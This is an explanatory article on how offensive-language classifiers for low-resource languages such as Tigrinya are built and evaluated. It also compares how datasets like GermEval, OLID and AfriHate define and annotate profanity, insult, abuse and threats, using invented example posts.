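# Classifying offensive language in low-resource languages: how profanity, insult and abuse are defined and annotated

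## What is offensive-language classification, and what makes a language low-resource?

Offensive-language classification is the automatic sorting of written posts by whether and how they offend. It belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It is useful to social media platforms, which receive far more posts than their staff can read. Research goes back at least to Spertus's 1997 work on "flaming", and *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) lists some of the names the field has used since, including cyberbullying, harassment, toxicity and hate speech. Some classifiers decide only whether a post is offensive, while others choose among several classes, such as profanity (swearing at no one in particular), insult (disparaging a person), abuse (degrading someone as a member of a despised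 group) and "other" (everything inoffensive).

### One post, from text to decision

Suppose someone comments under a video about city buses: "Damn, late again, and the driver is a useless donkey." A classifier splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into a list of numbers that represents the whole comment. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in a classifier for Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia. An encoder maps the comment x to a vector h, and a final layer computes z = Wh + b. Training sets the weights W and b, and z contains one raw score for each label.

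A classifier that has to pick a single class usually converts the raw scores with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the bus comment has raw scores of 0.0 for other, 1.0 for profanity, 2.0 for insult and 0.1 for abuse, the softmax gives 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.09, so the label is insult. Gaim's team wanted several labels per comment (abusive or not, its sentiment, its topic), so they applied the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), to each raw score z separately and set the cut-off for assigning a label at 0.5.

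That is all the classifier does, and people write the rule that determines whether an insult with a score of 0.61 stays online. A platform might delete insults that score above 0.95, send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a moderator, and leave plain swearing alone. The bus comment would then go to a moderator, who might open the thread, which the classifier did not see, find that the driver is the writer's brother and has answered with a joke, and leave the comment up. People also decided much earlier what counts as an insult and which posts to use as examples. Kiritchenko and colleagues see automation as partial relief for human moderators, who report high rates of burn-out, depression and post-traumatic stress, but argue that users must be able to appeal an automatic decision to a person.

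The example also shows why researchers want finer classes than "offensive or not". With one offensive label, the platform could not review insults and ignore swearing. In work summarised by Kiritchenko's team, Banko and colleagues compared definitions from industry, government and online communities, and recommended fine-grained classes that account for the target and what will happen to the post afterwards. Gaim's team describe their own single "abusive" label as a limitation because it groups hate speech with harassment and milder offence.

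Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) write in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* that binary classification is easier to scale, while schemes with finer classes need more data and more complicated annotation. These needs are hardest to meet in a language with few labelled posts.

### Training, fine-tuning and prompting

A labelled dataset is a collection of posts that human annotators have sorted into classes. Nine native speakers labelled the 13,717 YouTube comments in the Tigrinya dataset. It has a training set of 12,317 comments, from which the model learns, a validation set of 500 for checking progress during training, and a test set of 900 for the final score. The model must not train on the test comments, because it can do well on posts it has already processed without being able to handle new ones. Most training comments had one annotator, but each test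 comment had two, and a pair of experts settled the 354 cases where the two disagreed on at least one task. Proportions vary between projects. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), a study of hate speech detection in 14 languages, describes an 80/10/10 split.

Twelve thousand comments are too few to teach a neural network a language from scratch, so researchers start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large amount of unlabeled text. For classification they usually choose an encoder, which turns text into vectors but cannot write text. Encoders typically learn by filling in hidden tokens. In *mmBERT*, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) hid 30% of the tokens in the first phase of training their multilingual encoder and 5% in the last. They note that encoders mostly remain below a billion parameters (adjustable weights) and are still the predominant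 choice for classification where speed matters.

Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training, this time on the labelled posts. The model predicts a label, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the annotator's label, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. In the Tigrinya experiments, this took at most six passes through the training set, and fewer if the validation score stopped improving.

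Prompting skips this second round. The researcher describes the task in words to a large language model, a much bigger network that generates text, and asks for a label, without changing the model's weights. The prompt can contain instructions only (zero-shot prompting) or include a handful of labelled examples as well (few-shot prompting). Prompting appeals to researchers working on languages with hardly any labelled posts because it reduces the need for training data, but somebody still has to label a test set to check the answers.

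### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of posts that get the right label. It can hide a great deal. Imagine a test set of 200 posts, of which 160 are "other", and a classifier with these results:

| Class | Posts in the class | Times predicted | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 160 | 160 | 150 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
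| Profanity | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Insult | 16 | 18 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Abuse | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Precision is the number of correct predictions of a class divided by all predictions of that class. Of the 18 posts that the classifier labelled as insults, 10 were insults, so precision is 10/18, or 0.56. Low precision means false alarms. Recall divides the same 10 by the number of insults that were there to find, 16, which gives 0.63. Low recall means misses. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

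F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by labelling everything an insult, which gives perfect recall but very low precision. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here (0.94 + 0.80 + 0.59 + 0.33)/4, or about 0.66. Accuracy for the same classifier is 177/200, or 88.5%. Macro-F1 is lower because it gives the four abuse posts as much weight as the 160 harmless ones.

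The same gap between accuracy and macro-F1 appears in real results. Gaim's team fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), a general multilingual encoder from 2019, to sort Tigrinya comments into four kinds of sentiment. The model reached 59% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 30 out of 100. On the abusive-or-not task, where the test set has 450 comments of each class, both figures were 81.

On that second task, the best fine-tuned model was TiRoBERTa, a small encoder pretrained only on Tigrinya, with a macro-F1 of 86.7. GPT-4o scored 71.1 with zero-shot prompting. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 59.2 with no examples and 79.3 with a few. Bokaei and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuned models beat zero-shot prompting in all 14 of their languages. Their strongest prompted model was also GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so neither comparison shows how large the gap is for the language models of late 2026.

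### What a low-resource language lacks

Fine-tuning needs labelled posts and a pretrained model, and both require raw text, tools and people. A low-resource language is short of some or all of these, but the term has no agreed threshold. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 NLP papers, found definitions based on money and politics, speakers and experts, data and software, and how much say a community has in what gets built. The most common criterion, at 39.8%, was a lack of labelled data.

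Most languages have few or no labelled datasets of offensive language. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) covers 135 datasets of hateful, abusive or offensive text in 36 languages. English had 55, Italian and German had eight each, Arabic had five, and a dozen languages and varieties, including Hausa and Urdu, had one each. The count is probably too low for smaller languages, because the survey relied on an existing catalogue and the first pages of English keyword searches. For example, it includes no Amharic dataset, although *AfriHate* (2025) cites two papers on Amharic data. *AfriHate* itself added 15 datasets for African languages, of which there are more than 2,000. English also has far more labelled text, with 360,494 posts in the collections that Bokaei's team used, compared with 7,000 for Persian and 5,014 for Malay.

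Several studies call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Swahili is low-resource by that rule, but *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) places it in a middle tier because it has more curated datasets than Hausa. Both classifications are defensible, since the first measures raw text and the second curated datasets.

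Researchers also need language-identification software to find posts in a language. Many popular tools cover only about 200 languages, according to *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026). Tools that cover far more languages rely mostly on religious texts as training data for the rarer ones. A program trained on Bible verses is poorly suited to recognising an angry comment full of slang, and annotators never see the comments it misses.

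Pretrained models have spread to more languages faster than the other resources have. XLM-R covers 100 languages and mmBERT covers 1,833. But mmBERT trained on 1,723 of its languages only in a short final phase, because they had so little text that longer training would have repeated it too often. Specialised pretraining still helped for Tigrinya. TiRoBERTa beat the base version of XLM-R by more than five points on classifying abusiveness.

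Annotators can also be hard to find for low-resource languages. *CommonLID* relied on volunteers who could read under-served languages, and only 12.9% of its lines got a second annotator, even though identifying a line's language is far less unpleasant than annotating insults.

The number of speakers does not determine whether a language is low-resource. Tigrinya has about 10 million speakers but, according to Gaim's team, minimal datasets, tools and models. Finnish has only about 5 million speakers, but *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023), which proposes 11 dimensions for rating languages, uses it as an example of a smaller language that is not low-resource. More than 80% of Senegal's population speaks Wolof, yet *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026)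 cites a review of over 1,900 papers on African languages in which only 32 dealt with Wolof.

Hämäläinen, in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021), objects to how researchers use the term "low-resource". They have applied it to Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Dutch, but he argues that where a language has millions of speakers, the material exists and researchers should annotate it. The Tigrinya project partly supports this. Its team easily collected 4.1 million comments from 52 YouTube channels but had to pay for native speakers' time, and some of the papers in the *Zeno's Paradox* analysis name that kind of cost as the obstacle. "Low-resource" is therefore most useful when an author specifies which resource is missing.

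### Dialects, mixed languages and two scripts

A well-supported language can contain poorly supported varieties. Wang's team found five datasets for Arabic and one for Levantine, the Arabic of Syria, Lebanon and their neighbours. Software and people both have trouble telling such varieties apart. In *CommonLID*, 2,043 lines received two conflicting labels, and in 1,218 of them both labels were kinds of Arabic. Language identification tools do worse on social media text and non-standard varieties, even in English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists dialects and mixed-language text alongside low-resource languages among the areas where toxicity detection is least mature. Mbaye's team point out that a task can also be short of data in an otherwise well-resourced language.

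Code-mixing, often called code-switching, is the use of two or more languages in one post. Hinglish, for example, mixes Hindi and English, and city speakers of Wolof mix in French. A multilingual dataset is not code-mixed if each post uses only one language. Wang's survey includes nine code-mixed datasets, all of which include English, so it lists no Wolof–French dataset for training a classifier.

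The use of two scripts is a separate complication. Tigrinya has its own Ge'ez script, but about 64% of the comments that Gaim's team collected contained Latin letters, in spellings that the writers improvised. Wolof has an official Latin spelling, which few people follow, and an older Arabic-based script, Ajami. A computer treats the same word in two scripts as two unrelated strings, and improvised spelling creates even more. For this reason, Gaim's team included both scripts, but reversed their natural proportions in the comments they chose for annotation, with 70% in Ge'ez and 30% in Latin letters or a mixture.

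## How are profanity, insult and abuse told apart?

The four-class scheme of profanity, insult, abuse and other comes from GermEval 2018, a shared task on German tweets, and builders of later datasets in other languages adopted all or part of it. In a shared task, research teams train classifiers on posts labelled by the organisers, who then compare the results on one test set. German has plenty of text and software, but in 2018 it had little data for this task. In *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task*, Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer (2018) mention only one earlier public dataset, with about 500 tweets, whereas they collected and labelled 8,541.

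### The three offensive classes

Profanity is the use of swearwords or curses without meaning to insult anyone. The organisers give "Scheiße" (shit) and "Zur Hölle!" (to hell) as examples, associate the class with youth language, and point out that people also swear to stress something positive. Because swearing often accompanies an insult, they label a tweet as profanity only if its profane words do not target a specific person or group and it contains no separate signs of insult or abuse.

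In an insult, the writer clearly wants to offend someone. Wiegand and colleagues define insult as ascribing "negatively evaluated qualities or deficiencies" to people, or labelling them as unworthy or unvalued. Whether a remark is an insult depends on the community, the social situation and the wording. The wording has to be a conventional way of insulting people, which different readers would judge similarly.

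Abuse has a narrower meaning here than in everyday English. It means degrading someone by ascribing to them a social identity that a "(perceived) majority of society" judges negatively, as shameful, unworthy, morally objectionable or marginal. The writer treats the target as a representative of a group and the group's supposed faults as "universal, omnipresent and unchangeable". The organisers also count dehumanising anyone as abuse, even a single individual without reference to a group, for example by calling a person scum or vermin.

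Whether a tweet counts as insult or abuse can depend on its target. GermEval's *Call for Participation* (2019) classifies a tweet calling the fashion designer Karl Lagerfeld "strunzdumm" (extremely stupid) as an insult, and a complaint about "strunzdumme" migrants presenting a breakfast television programme as abuse. Both tweets use the same adjective, but the complaint applies it to people whom the writer identifies only as migrants.

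### A decision procedure

The organisers' overview contains definitions but no order in which to check them. The following order is a reconstruction from those definitions:

1. Set the post aside if the annotator cannot understand it, if it is incomplete, if it depends on an image, if it consists only of hashtags or usernames, or if its only insults or abuse express somebody else's view.
2. Label it abuse if the writer degrades someone as a representative of a despised group or dehumanises anyone.
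3. Otherwise, label it an insult if the writer tries to offend a person by ascribing bad qualities or low worth to them.
4. Otherwise, label it profanity if it contains swearing or cursing.
5. Label everything that remains other.

The organisers label a tweet as profanity only if it shows no signs of abuse or insult, so profanity has to come after both. It is less certain that abuse should come before insult. They describe abuse as the stronger form, which suggests that it should take precedence, but they give no rule for a tweet that both insults one person and degrades a group.

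Here is how the procedure handles ten invented posts:

| Post | What decides the label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Damn, what a beautiful goal that was!" | Swearing for emphasis, aimed at nobody | Profanity |
| "The new mayor is lazy and rather dim." | Bad qualities ascribed to a person, without swearwords | Insult |
| "Damn, late again, and the driver is a useless donkey." | Swearing and an insult together | Insult |
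| "My landlord is vermin, and everybody knows it." | Dehumanises an individual | Abuse |
| "Valley people are born thieves, every one of them." | A permanent fault ascribed to a whole group | Abuse, if most people look down on the group |
| "My boss called me a lazy cow this morning." | The only insult is the boss's | Set aside |
| "Wonderful parking, you really are a genius." | Praise that is probably mockery | Insult if the annotator sees irony, otherwise other |
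| "Go to hell, Martin, and stay there." | A curse aimed at a person, with no bad quality | Probably insult |
| "I know which bus you take home. Be careful." | A threat, with no bad quality, group or swearword | Other |
| "#valleythieves #sendthemhome" | Nothing but hashtags | Set aside |

The curse at Martin fits no definition well. It targets a person, so it cannot be profanity, but the writer does not ascribe any quality to Martin. Insult is the closest class because the writer obviously wants to offend. The rule that profanity has no target also needs interpretation, since one of GermEval's official examples of profanity is a crude compliment on a named user's body. That tweet targets a person too, but it is presumably not classed as an insult because the writer is admiring her.

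The "donkey" and "vermin" posts get different labels, although both compare people to animals. Comparing someone to something non-human is evidently not enough for abuse, since GermEval's examples of insults include a tweet calling a character in a television crime series a "Presswurst", a sausage. A plausible test is whether the word refers to something people exterminate or throw away, as "vermin" and "scum" do, whereas "donkey" is a conventional way to call someone stupid. The organisers do not state a test, so annotators would have to decide for themselves about "rat", "parasite" or "pig".

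### The posts that get no label

The organisers removed posts labelled HUNH or EXEMPT. HUNH marks an utterance that the annotator does not understand. Bad spelling and grammar are not enough for this label, but a grammatical sentence gets it if its meaning is unclear to the annotator. EXEMPT covers the other exclusions in step 1.

These exclusions affect many posts. In 2018, three annotators labelled the same 300 tweets, and 60 of the tweets received a HUNH or EXEMPT label from at least one of them. In 2019, 94 of 300 tweets received one of these labels from at least one of four annotators. The organisers had also removed retweets before labelling, because it is often hard to know whether the person retweeting shares the view. They removed tweets with web links as well, because the offence may be visible only on the linked page.

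Each rule has a good reason. A text classifier has no access to the photo that turns "lovely family" into an insult. With bare hashtags, a classifier can learn to rely on the tag and ignore the rest of the post. *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language* (Seemann, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared nine datasets and found this risk in HatEval, an English and Spanish collection whose annotators had labelled every tweet containing #BuildThatWall as hate speech.

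But a platform cannot exclude posts in this way. It will receive the comment about the boss and the lazy cow, and GermEval's training data contains few or no examples of people reporting insults against themselves. A classifier trained on that data may well flag the comment because of the word "cow", and so penalise someone for describing how another person treated them. Excluding utterances that an annotator does not understand carries a similar risk in languages with varied dialects and improvised spelling, where the annotator's background determines which posts stay in the dataset.

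Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me*, handled quotation differently. They labelled whether each swearword in a set of English tweets was abusive, meaning that it was intended to insult or abuse a person or group, including through ordinary name-calling. In a trial round, they found a tweet defending a man called Russ against "everyone" who swears at him. The quoted swearword is an insult, but the writer is on Russ's side. They kept such tweets and labelled them by the writer's intention, so they marked this one as not abusive. This seems the better solution for training a classifier that will be used on text containing quotations, although it requires annotators to judge intentions.

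### Explicit and implicit offence

An insult can be obvious even if none of its words are offensive. In *Overview of GermEval Task 2, 2019 Shared Task*, Struß, Siegel and colleagues (2019) kept the four classes and added a distinction between explicit and implicit offence to cover such cases. In explicit offence, the writer directly expresses hate, condemnation or a sense of superiority towards a target. In implicit offence, the reader has to infer this attitude from properties the writer ascribes to the target, or from irony, sarcasm or wordplay.

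Their examples come from the 2018 tweets. One writer tells another that their childhood swing must have stood too close to the wall. To understand this as "you are stupid", the reader has to infer that the child hit the wall and that this affected the child's brain. Another writer claims that refugees leave their families to die at home and sarcastically calls this "very honourable". A third puns on the name of Heiko Maas, then a German minister, and "Mittelmaß", the German word for mediocrity.

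The remaining boundary case is a tweet whose author has "seen" obvious dementia in a man. Struß and colleagues classify it as implicit, although the text states the accusation, because of its tone. The wording is too casual for a serious illness, so a reader concludes that the writer is sneering and not offering a diagnosis.

A post can be explicit without containing swearwords or naming its target. The invented post about the lazy, dim mayor is explicit because "dim" directly expresses the writer's low opinion. The sarcastic praise for someone's parking is implicit. The organisers label a tweet explicit if it contains both kinds of offence, so the implicit class contains only tweets whose offence is entirely indirect.

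By this definition, 393 (13.6%) of the offensive tweets in the 2018 data were implicit. The organisers write that they left profanity out of this exercise because it is explicit by definition. But their totals add up to 2,890, the number of all offensive tweets in the 2018 data, including 119 labelled as profanity. If those 119 should be excluded, the implicit share is 14.2%. The difference is small, and the exact share is uncertain anyway because the annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were implicit.

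Some implicit insults are impossible to recognise from a single post. Seemann and colleagues found a GermEval tweet, labelled offensive, in which the writer tells someone, "You are young and beautiful." They suspect that the annotators' decision depended on missing context. They report that the annotation guidelines call for careful consideration of context, but the published data contain only the text of each tweet. To learn from this example, a classifier would have to treat a compliment as offensive.

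### What people use swearwords for

A separate profanity class is worthwhile only if people often swear without attacking anyone. Two studies of English tweets measured this directly.

In *Why Swear*, Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018) used 7,800 tweets containing vulgar words, written by people in the United States who had answered a survey about themselves. Seven crowd workers each chose one of six functions for each of the 8,524 vulgar words. The majority choice became the label, and one of the researchers broke ties.

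| Function | Meaning | Share of vulgar words |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Strengthens a statement or feeling | 29.8% |
| Emotion | Expresses the writer's own feelings or attitude | 24.8% |
| Auxiliary | A manner of speaking, with none of the other functions | 17.0% |
| Aggression | Intended to harm the person or group that the tweet is about | 15.2% |
| Non-vulgar | For example, part of a film title | 8.2% |
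| Group identity | Marks membership of a social group | 4.7% |

Fewer than one vulgar word in six was aggressive. The choice of word did not determine whether a use was aggressive, because the common swearwords had several functions. "Ass" was aggressive in 116 of its 747 uses and a manner of speaking in 352. Only a few words, such as "asshole", were aggressive more than 80% of the time.

Pamungkas and colleagues selected 1,320 tweets with swearwords from the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), an English collection in which any profanity makes a tweet offensive. They judged separately whether each of the 1,511 swearwords was used abusively. Two of the researchers labelled every swearword, and the third settled their 216 disagreements. They classed 620 uses as abusive and 891 as not abusive. Even among the swearwords in tweets that OLID counts as offensive, 728 out of 1,296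 (56%) were not abusive.

Most swearing was harmless in all the studies, but the figures for individual words differ widely. "Shit" was abusive in 34% of its uses in the OLID tweets and aggressive in less than 5% of its uses in Holgate's. Much of that gap probably comes from how the tweets were collected, because OLID's creators searched for offensive content, whereas Holgate's team used the ordinary timelines of survey participants. The annotation questions also differed, so a swearword that added to a hostile message could be abusive for Pamungkas's team, while Holgate's annotators could classify it as emphasis or emotion. A word list that gives each swearword a fixed score would therefore be wrong on at least one of these collections.

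Telling these uses apart is harder than noticing a swearword. In the OLID tweets, very short messages and references to unfamiliar events caused many of the disagreements, and sometimes a laughing emoji was the only sign that an apparent insult was a joke. Holgate's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.506, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. When the majority decided that a word signalled group identity, 17% of the individual judgements were for aggression. Some of those words are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves.

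### One label for three different things

Each class is defined by a different criterion. Profanity depends on word choice, insult on how the writer treats a person, and abuse on whether the writer attacks a group or goes as far as dehumanising someone. A post can have all of these features, but the annotator has to choose one label.

This loses information. The label for the post about the late bus does not show that its writer also swore, and the label for the vermin post does not show whether the target was a landlord or an ethnic group. A moderator cannot isolate attacks on minorities by filtering for abuse, because the scheme also counts some purely personal attacks on individuals as abuse.

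The order of the classes is also a poor measure of harm. "Valley people are all stingy, they can't help it" may be abuse, while a long, vicious attack on one schoolgirl's appearance is an insult unless its author dehumanises her. A platform that always punished abuse more severely than insults could therefore punish the remark about valley people more severely than the attack on the schoolgirl, even though the attack is more harmful.

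An alternative is to ask separate questions. OLID's annotators decided first whether a tweet was offensive, then whether the offence had a target, and then whether the target was an individual, a group or something else. A scheme for the ten invented posts might ask whether there is swearing, whom the post attacks and whether it dehumanises them. The bus post contains swearing and attacks an individual, but does not dehumanise them. The landlord post also attacks an individual, and dehumanises them without swearing. If annotators also recorded whether the group is a despised one, a program could work out the GermEval labels from the answers, but not the answers from the labels. Separate questions take annotators longer, though, which may mean fewer labelled posts in a language with few annotators.

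### Whose intention, and whose contempt?

The definitions of profanity and insult both refer to the writer's intention, which an annotator can only guess from the text. Vidgen and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Seemann's team, recommend leaving intention out of definitions of abusive content. Pamungkas and colleagues instead made intention decisive, because otherwise they could not tell an insult from a quotation of one.

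The GermEval definition offers a middle way between these positions because it requires an insult to use conventional means that people judge consistently. An annotator can then ask what a competent reader in that community would think the writer is doing, without speculating about private motives. Under the guidelines, the label doesn't depend on the target's actual reaction either. According to Seemann's team, a remark can be an insult whether or not its target has reported it, and even if the target is dead.

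This works only if the annotator knows the community's conventions. An outsider may miss a local insult or take a friendly one seriously, and even an insider could not have known that the bus driver and the commenter were brothers. Political criticism is also difficult to label. Seemann's team disputed the "other" label on a tweet that compared Angela Merkel to a beautician and described her as fundamentally useless. Calling her useless ascribes a deficiency to a person, so it would be an insult under step 3. The annotators may have regarded the tweet as legitimate criticism of a chancellor, but the published definitions make no exception for politicians. They also make no exception for true statements. A tweet claiming that German politicians profit from black-market arms deals was labelled offensive, and Seemann's team argue that it would not be offensive if the claim were correct.

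Disputes of this kind were rare in their review. They sampled 500 tweets from each GermEval dataset and disagreed with four labels from 2018 and eight from 2019. This suggests that the labels are fairly reliable at separating offensive from inoffensive posts, but the review did not cover the distinctions between profanity, insult and abuse.

Abuse raises a different problem, because the annotator has to judge what a perceived majority of society despises and cannot learn this from the post alone. "Perceived" could mean perceived by the writer, the target or the annotator. "Society" is also unclear when people in several countries speak the language. Tigrinya speakers in Eritrea and in Ethiopia live among different majorities, and a group that is marginal in one country may be powerful in the other.

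Taken literally, the condition also protects only some groups. If most people respect valley people, then "born thieves, every one of them" is not abuse, even though the writer attributes a permanent fault to all of them. One defence is that degrading a group is more dangerous when a majority already looks down on it. But the label then depends on public attitudes, which change, so an old dataset may contain judgements that no longer hold.

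GermEval's examples do not resolve the ambiguity. In the tweet about migrants, the targets actually have the identity that society despises. In another official example of abuse, a vulgar tweet calls the Green party a party of child molesters, and the writer has attached the despised identity to the party's members. Both readings fit the definition, but they lead to different results. If attaching a despised identity is enough, calling one politician a criminal might also be abuse, and abuse becomes very hard to distinguish from a serious insult.

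### Where do threats belong?

Under the published definitions, the invented threat "I know which bus you take home. Be careful" is not profanity, insult or abuse, because it contains no swearing, attributes no bad qualities to anyone and treats nobody as a member of a group. It therefore falls into the same class as a comment about the weather, though an annotator might well refuse to apply the definitions so literally.

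Seemann's team report that the annotation guidelines contain additional labels for threats, curses, calls to action, stereotypes and several other features, but the organisers did not use these labels in the shared task. A threat that also contains an insult or a slur is classified by the insult or slur. A threat with neither does not fit naturally into any of the four classes. Seemann's team also report an instruction not to annotate utterances so unacceptable that software should filter them out automatically. If annotators followed it, some of the worst threats may have no label at all.

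Other projects classify threats in different ways. OLID's definition of offensive language includes them. HASOC, a 2019 shared task in English, Hindi and German, has a profanity class much like GermEval's and puts threats of violence in its "offensive" class, together with insults to individuals. The Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, which used English Wikipedia comments, had "threat" as one of six labels and allowed several labels per comment. This last approach is the most useful for moderation, because an annotator can mark a threat without deciding whether it is worse than a slur in the same comment.

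The gap matters because threats can require the most urgent response. Seemann's team describe German rules that would require social networks, from February 2022, to delete threats of murder and rape and report them to the Federal Criminal Police Office. A classifier with the four GermEval classes could not identify which posts to report. Schäfer (2023) instead based the scheme in *Bias Mitigation for Capturing Potentially Illegal Hate Speech* on German law, and labelled 1,385 short messages with four subcategories of illegal hate speech and classes for offensive and neutral language. This scheme suits a legal duty better, but its labels would need revision for a country with different laws.

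### Why keep the classes?

Despite these faults, the scheme lets a platform respond differently to swearing, insults and abuse, which a single offensive class would not. The distinction seems important because more than half of the swearwords in OLID's offensive tweets were not abusive.

The distinction also seems to help classifiers. Holgate and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the function of a vulgar word from its context, with a macro-F1 of 67.4 across the six functions. When they gave its predictions to an existing hate speech classifier as additional information, the classifier's F1 for hate speech rose from 33.6 to 39.7, and its macro-F1 over the three classes (hate speech, offensive language and neither) rose from 69.3 to 73.0. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2022), in *Investigating the role of swear words in abusive language detection tasks*, likewise found that predicting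 whether a swearword is abusive improved results on several standard datasets.

Even with these gains, the boundary is not easy to learn. Pamungkas and colleagues (2020) report a macro-F1 of 0.788 for a fine-tuned encoder, but a third class, for all the ordinary words, raises that average because the model recognised it almost perfectly. For the swearwords alone, F1 was 0.72 for harmless uses and 0.65 for abusive ones, on a test set with only about 150 swearwords. A platform that deleted posts based on such predictions would make many mistakes, but the predictions could still help moderators decide what to read first.

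A single label per post is relatively cheap for a team with little money, and the three offensive classes can be merged into one if there are too few examples to train on. Profanity is the most likely to need merging, with only 119 of the 8,541 tweets in the 2018 data. The most serious omission is threats, which is also the easiest to fix because annotators can tick a separate box for threats as well as choosing one of the four classes.

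## Do the categories stay the same across datasets and languages?

The categories differ across datasets and languages, even where the labels have almost the same names. In GermEval, "abuse" mostly means degrading people as members of a despised group. In *AfriHate*, a collection of datasets for 15 African languages, "abusive" means rude or insulting, and attacks on groups have a separate label, "hate". A researcher who merged the two collections by label name would put a slur against migrants in the same category as "you idiot".

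### The main alternatives

Many teams have adopted the scheme of the English OLID collection. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020) describe it in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, their report on a shared task called OffensEval 2020. Annotators answer up to three questions:

- **Level A:** Is the post offensive, meaning that it contains inappropriate language, insults or threats?
- **Level B:** If so, does it insult or threaten a target, or is it untargeted swearing?
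- **Level C:** If it has a target, is that an individual, a group with a common characteristic such as ethnicity or religion, or something else, such as an organisation or an event?

OffensEval 2020 had data in English, Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish, but only the English data has labels for Levels B and C. *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Identification for Low Resource Languages* (Gaikwad, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) introduced 2,499 Marathi tweets, also labelled only at Level A. The data in these five languages other than English therefore has only a binary label, offensive or not offensive.

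*A Dataset of Offensive Language in Kosovo Social Media* (Ajvazi and Hardmeier, 2022) is an exception, with 3,000 Albanian Facebook and YouTube comments labelled at all three levels. Of the 518 offensive comments, 397 targeted an individual, 45 a group and 31 something else, while 45 had no target. Forty-five attacks on groups are very few to train a classifier on, which may be why other teams with small datasets stopped at Level A.

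*AfriHate*'s annotators labelled each post as hate, abusive or neutral. Their guidelines define hate as expressing hatred towards a group or individual because of race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation or other characteristics, and also include threats of violence in this category. Abusive covers "bad language", including rude, insulting or belittling remarks intended to offend or harm an individual. Neutral posts contain no bad language. For each hateful post, the annotators also recorded one or more of six targets: ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion and other.

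Binary schemes differ in what they label. Some mark whether a post is offensive, and others whether it is hate speech. HatEval's hate label is narrower still, covering only attacks on women and immigrants. Seemann and colleagues found a HatEval tweet that threatens to hit somebody but is labelled "not hate speech", which is correct under that rule. A classifier trained on HatEval would learn to put such threats in the same class as harmless posts.

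### The same posts under each scheme

The next table applies the published definitions to eight of the invented posts from the four-class scheme and two new ones. The first word in the OLID column is also the post's binary label, offensive or not.

| Post | Four classes | OLID | Hate, abusive or neutral | Hate speech or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Damn, what a beautiful goal that was!" | Profanity | Offensive, untargeted | Abusive | Not |
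| "Damn, late again, and the driver is a useless donkey." | Insult | Offensive, targeted, individual | Abusive | Not |
| "My landlord is vermin, and everybody knows it." | Abuse | Offensive, targeted, individual | Abusive | Not |
| "Valley people are born thieves, every one of them." | Abuse, if most people look down on the group | Offensive, targeted, group | Hate | Hate speech |
| "Go to hell, Martin, and stay there." | Probably insult | Offensive, targeted, individual | Abusive | Not |
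| "I know which bus you take home. Be careful." | Other | Offensive, targeted, individual | Hate, as a threat of violence | Not |
| "My boss called me a lazy cow this morning." | Set aside | Unclear | Unclear | Not |
| "#valleythieves #sendthemhome" | Set aside | Offensive, targeted, group | Removed, as it has fewer than three words | Hate speech |
| "River Party voters are traitors, all of them." | Abuse, if "traitor" is a despised identity | Offensive, targeted, group | Hate (politics) | Depends on whether politics counts |
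| "This rotten government has wrecked the country." | Probably insult | Offensive, targeted, other | Unclear | Not |

The threat's label changes the most: it counts as harmless in the four-class scheme, offensive in OLID and hate in *AfriHate*, even though it does not mention a group. The cheerful swearing about the goal is offensive in OLID, and it cannot be neutral in *AfriHate* either if the annotators follow their guidelines literally. Only the four-class scheme and OLID's Level B distinguish this swearing from an insult.

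### What a conversion loses

Researchers with little data often convert one dataset's labels to another's scheme so that they can train on both datasets. To use a Bengali dataset with comments labelled overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or non-aggressive, Gaikwad's team relabelled both aggressive classes as offensive. They did the same with the combined "hate and offensive" class of a Hindi dataset. Pretraining XLM-R on the converted Bengali or Hindi data raised its macro-F1 on Marathi from 0.91 to between 0.93 and 0.94.

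That worked partly because the target was a binary label. A conversion is safe if all posts with the same old label belong under the same new one, but the table has several exceptions. The driver, the landlord and the threat have the same complete OLID label (offensive, targeted, individual), but the four-class scheme puts them in three different classes. No program could work out the four-class labels from the OLID labels, so a person would have to read the posts again.

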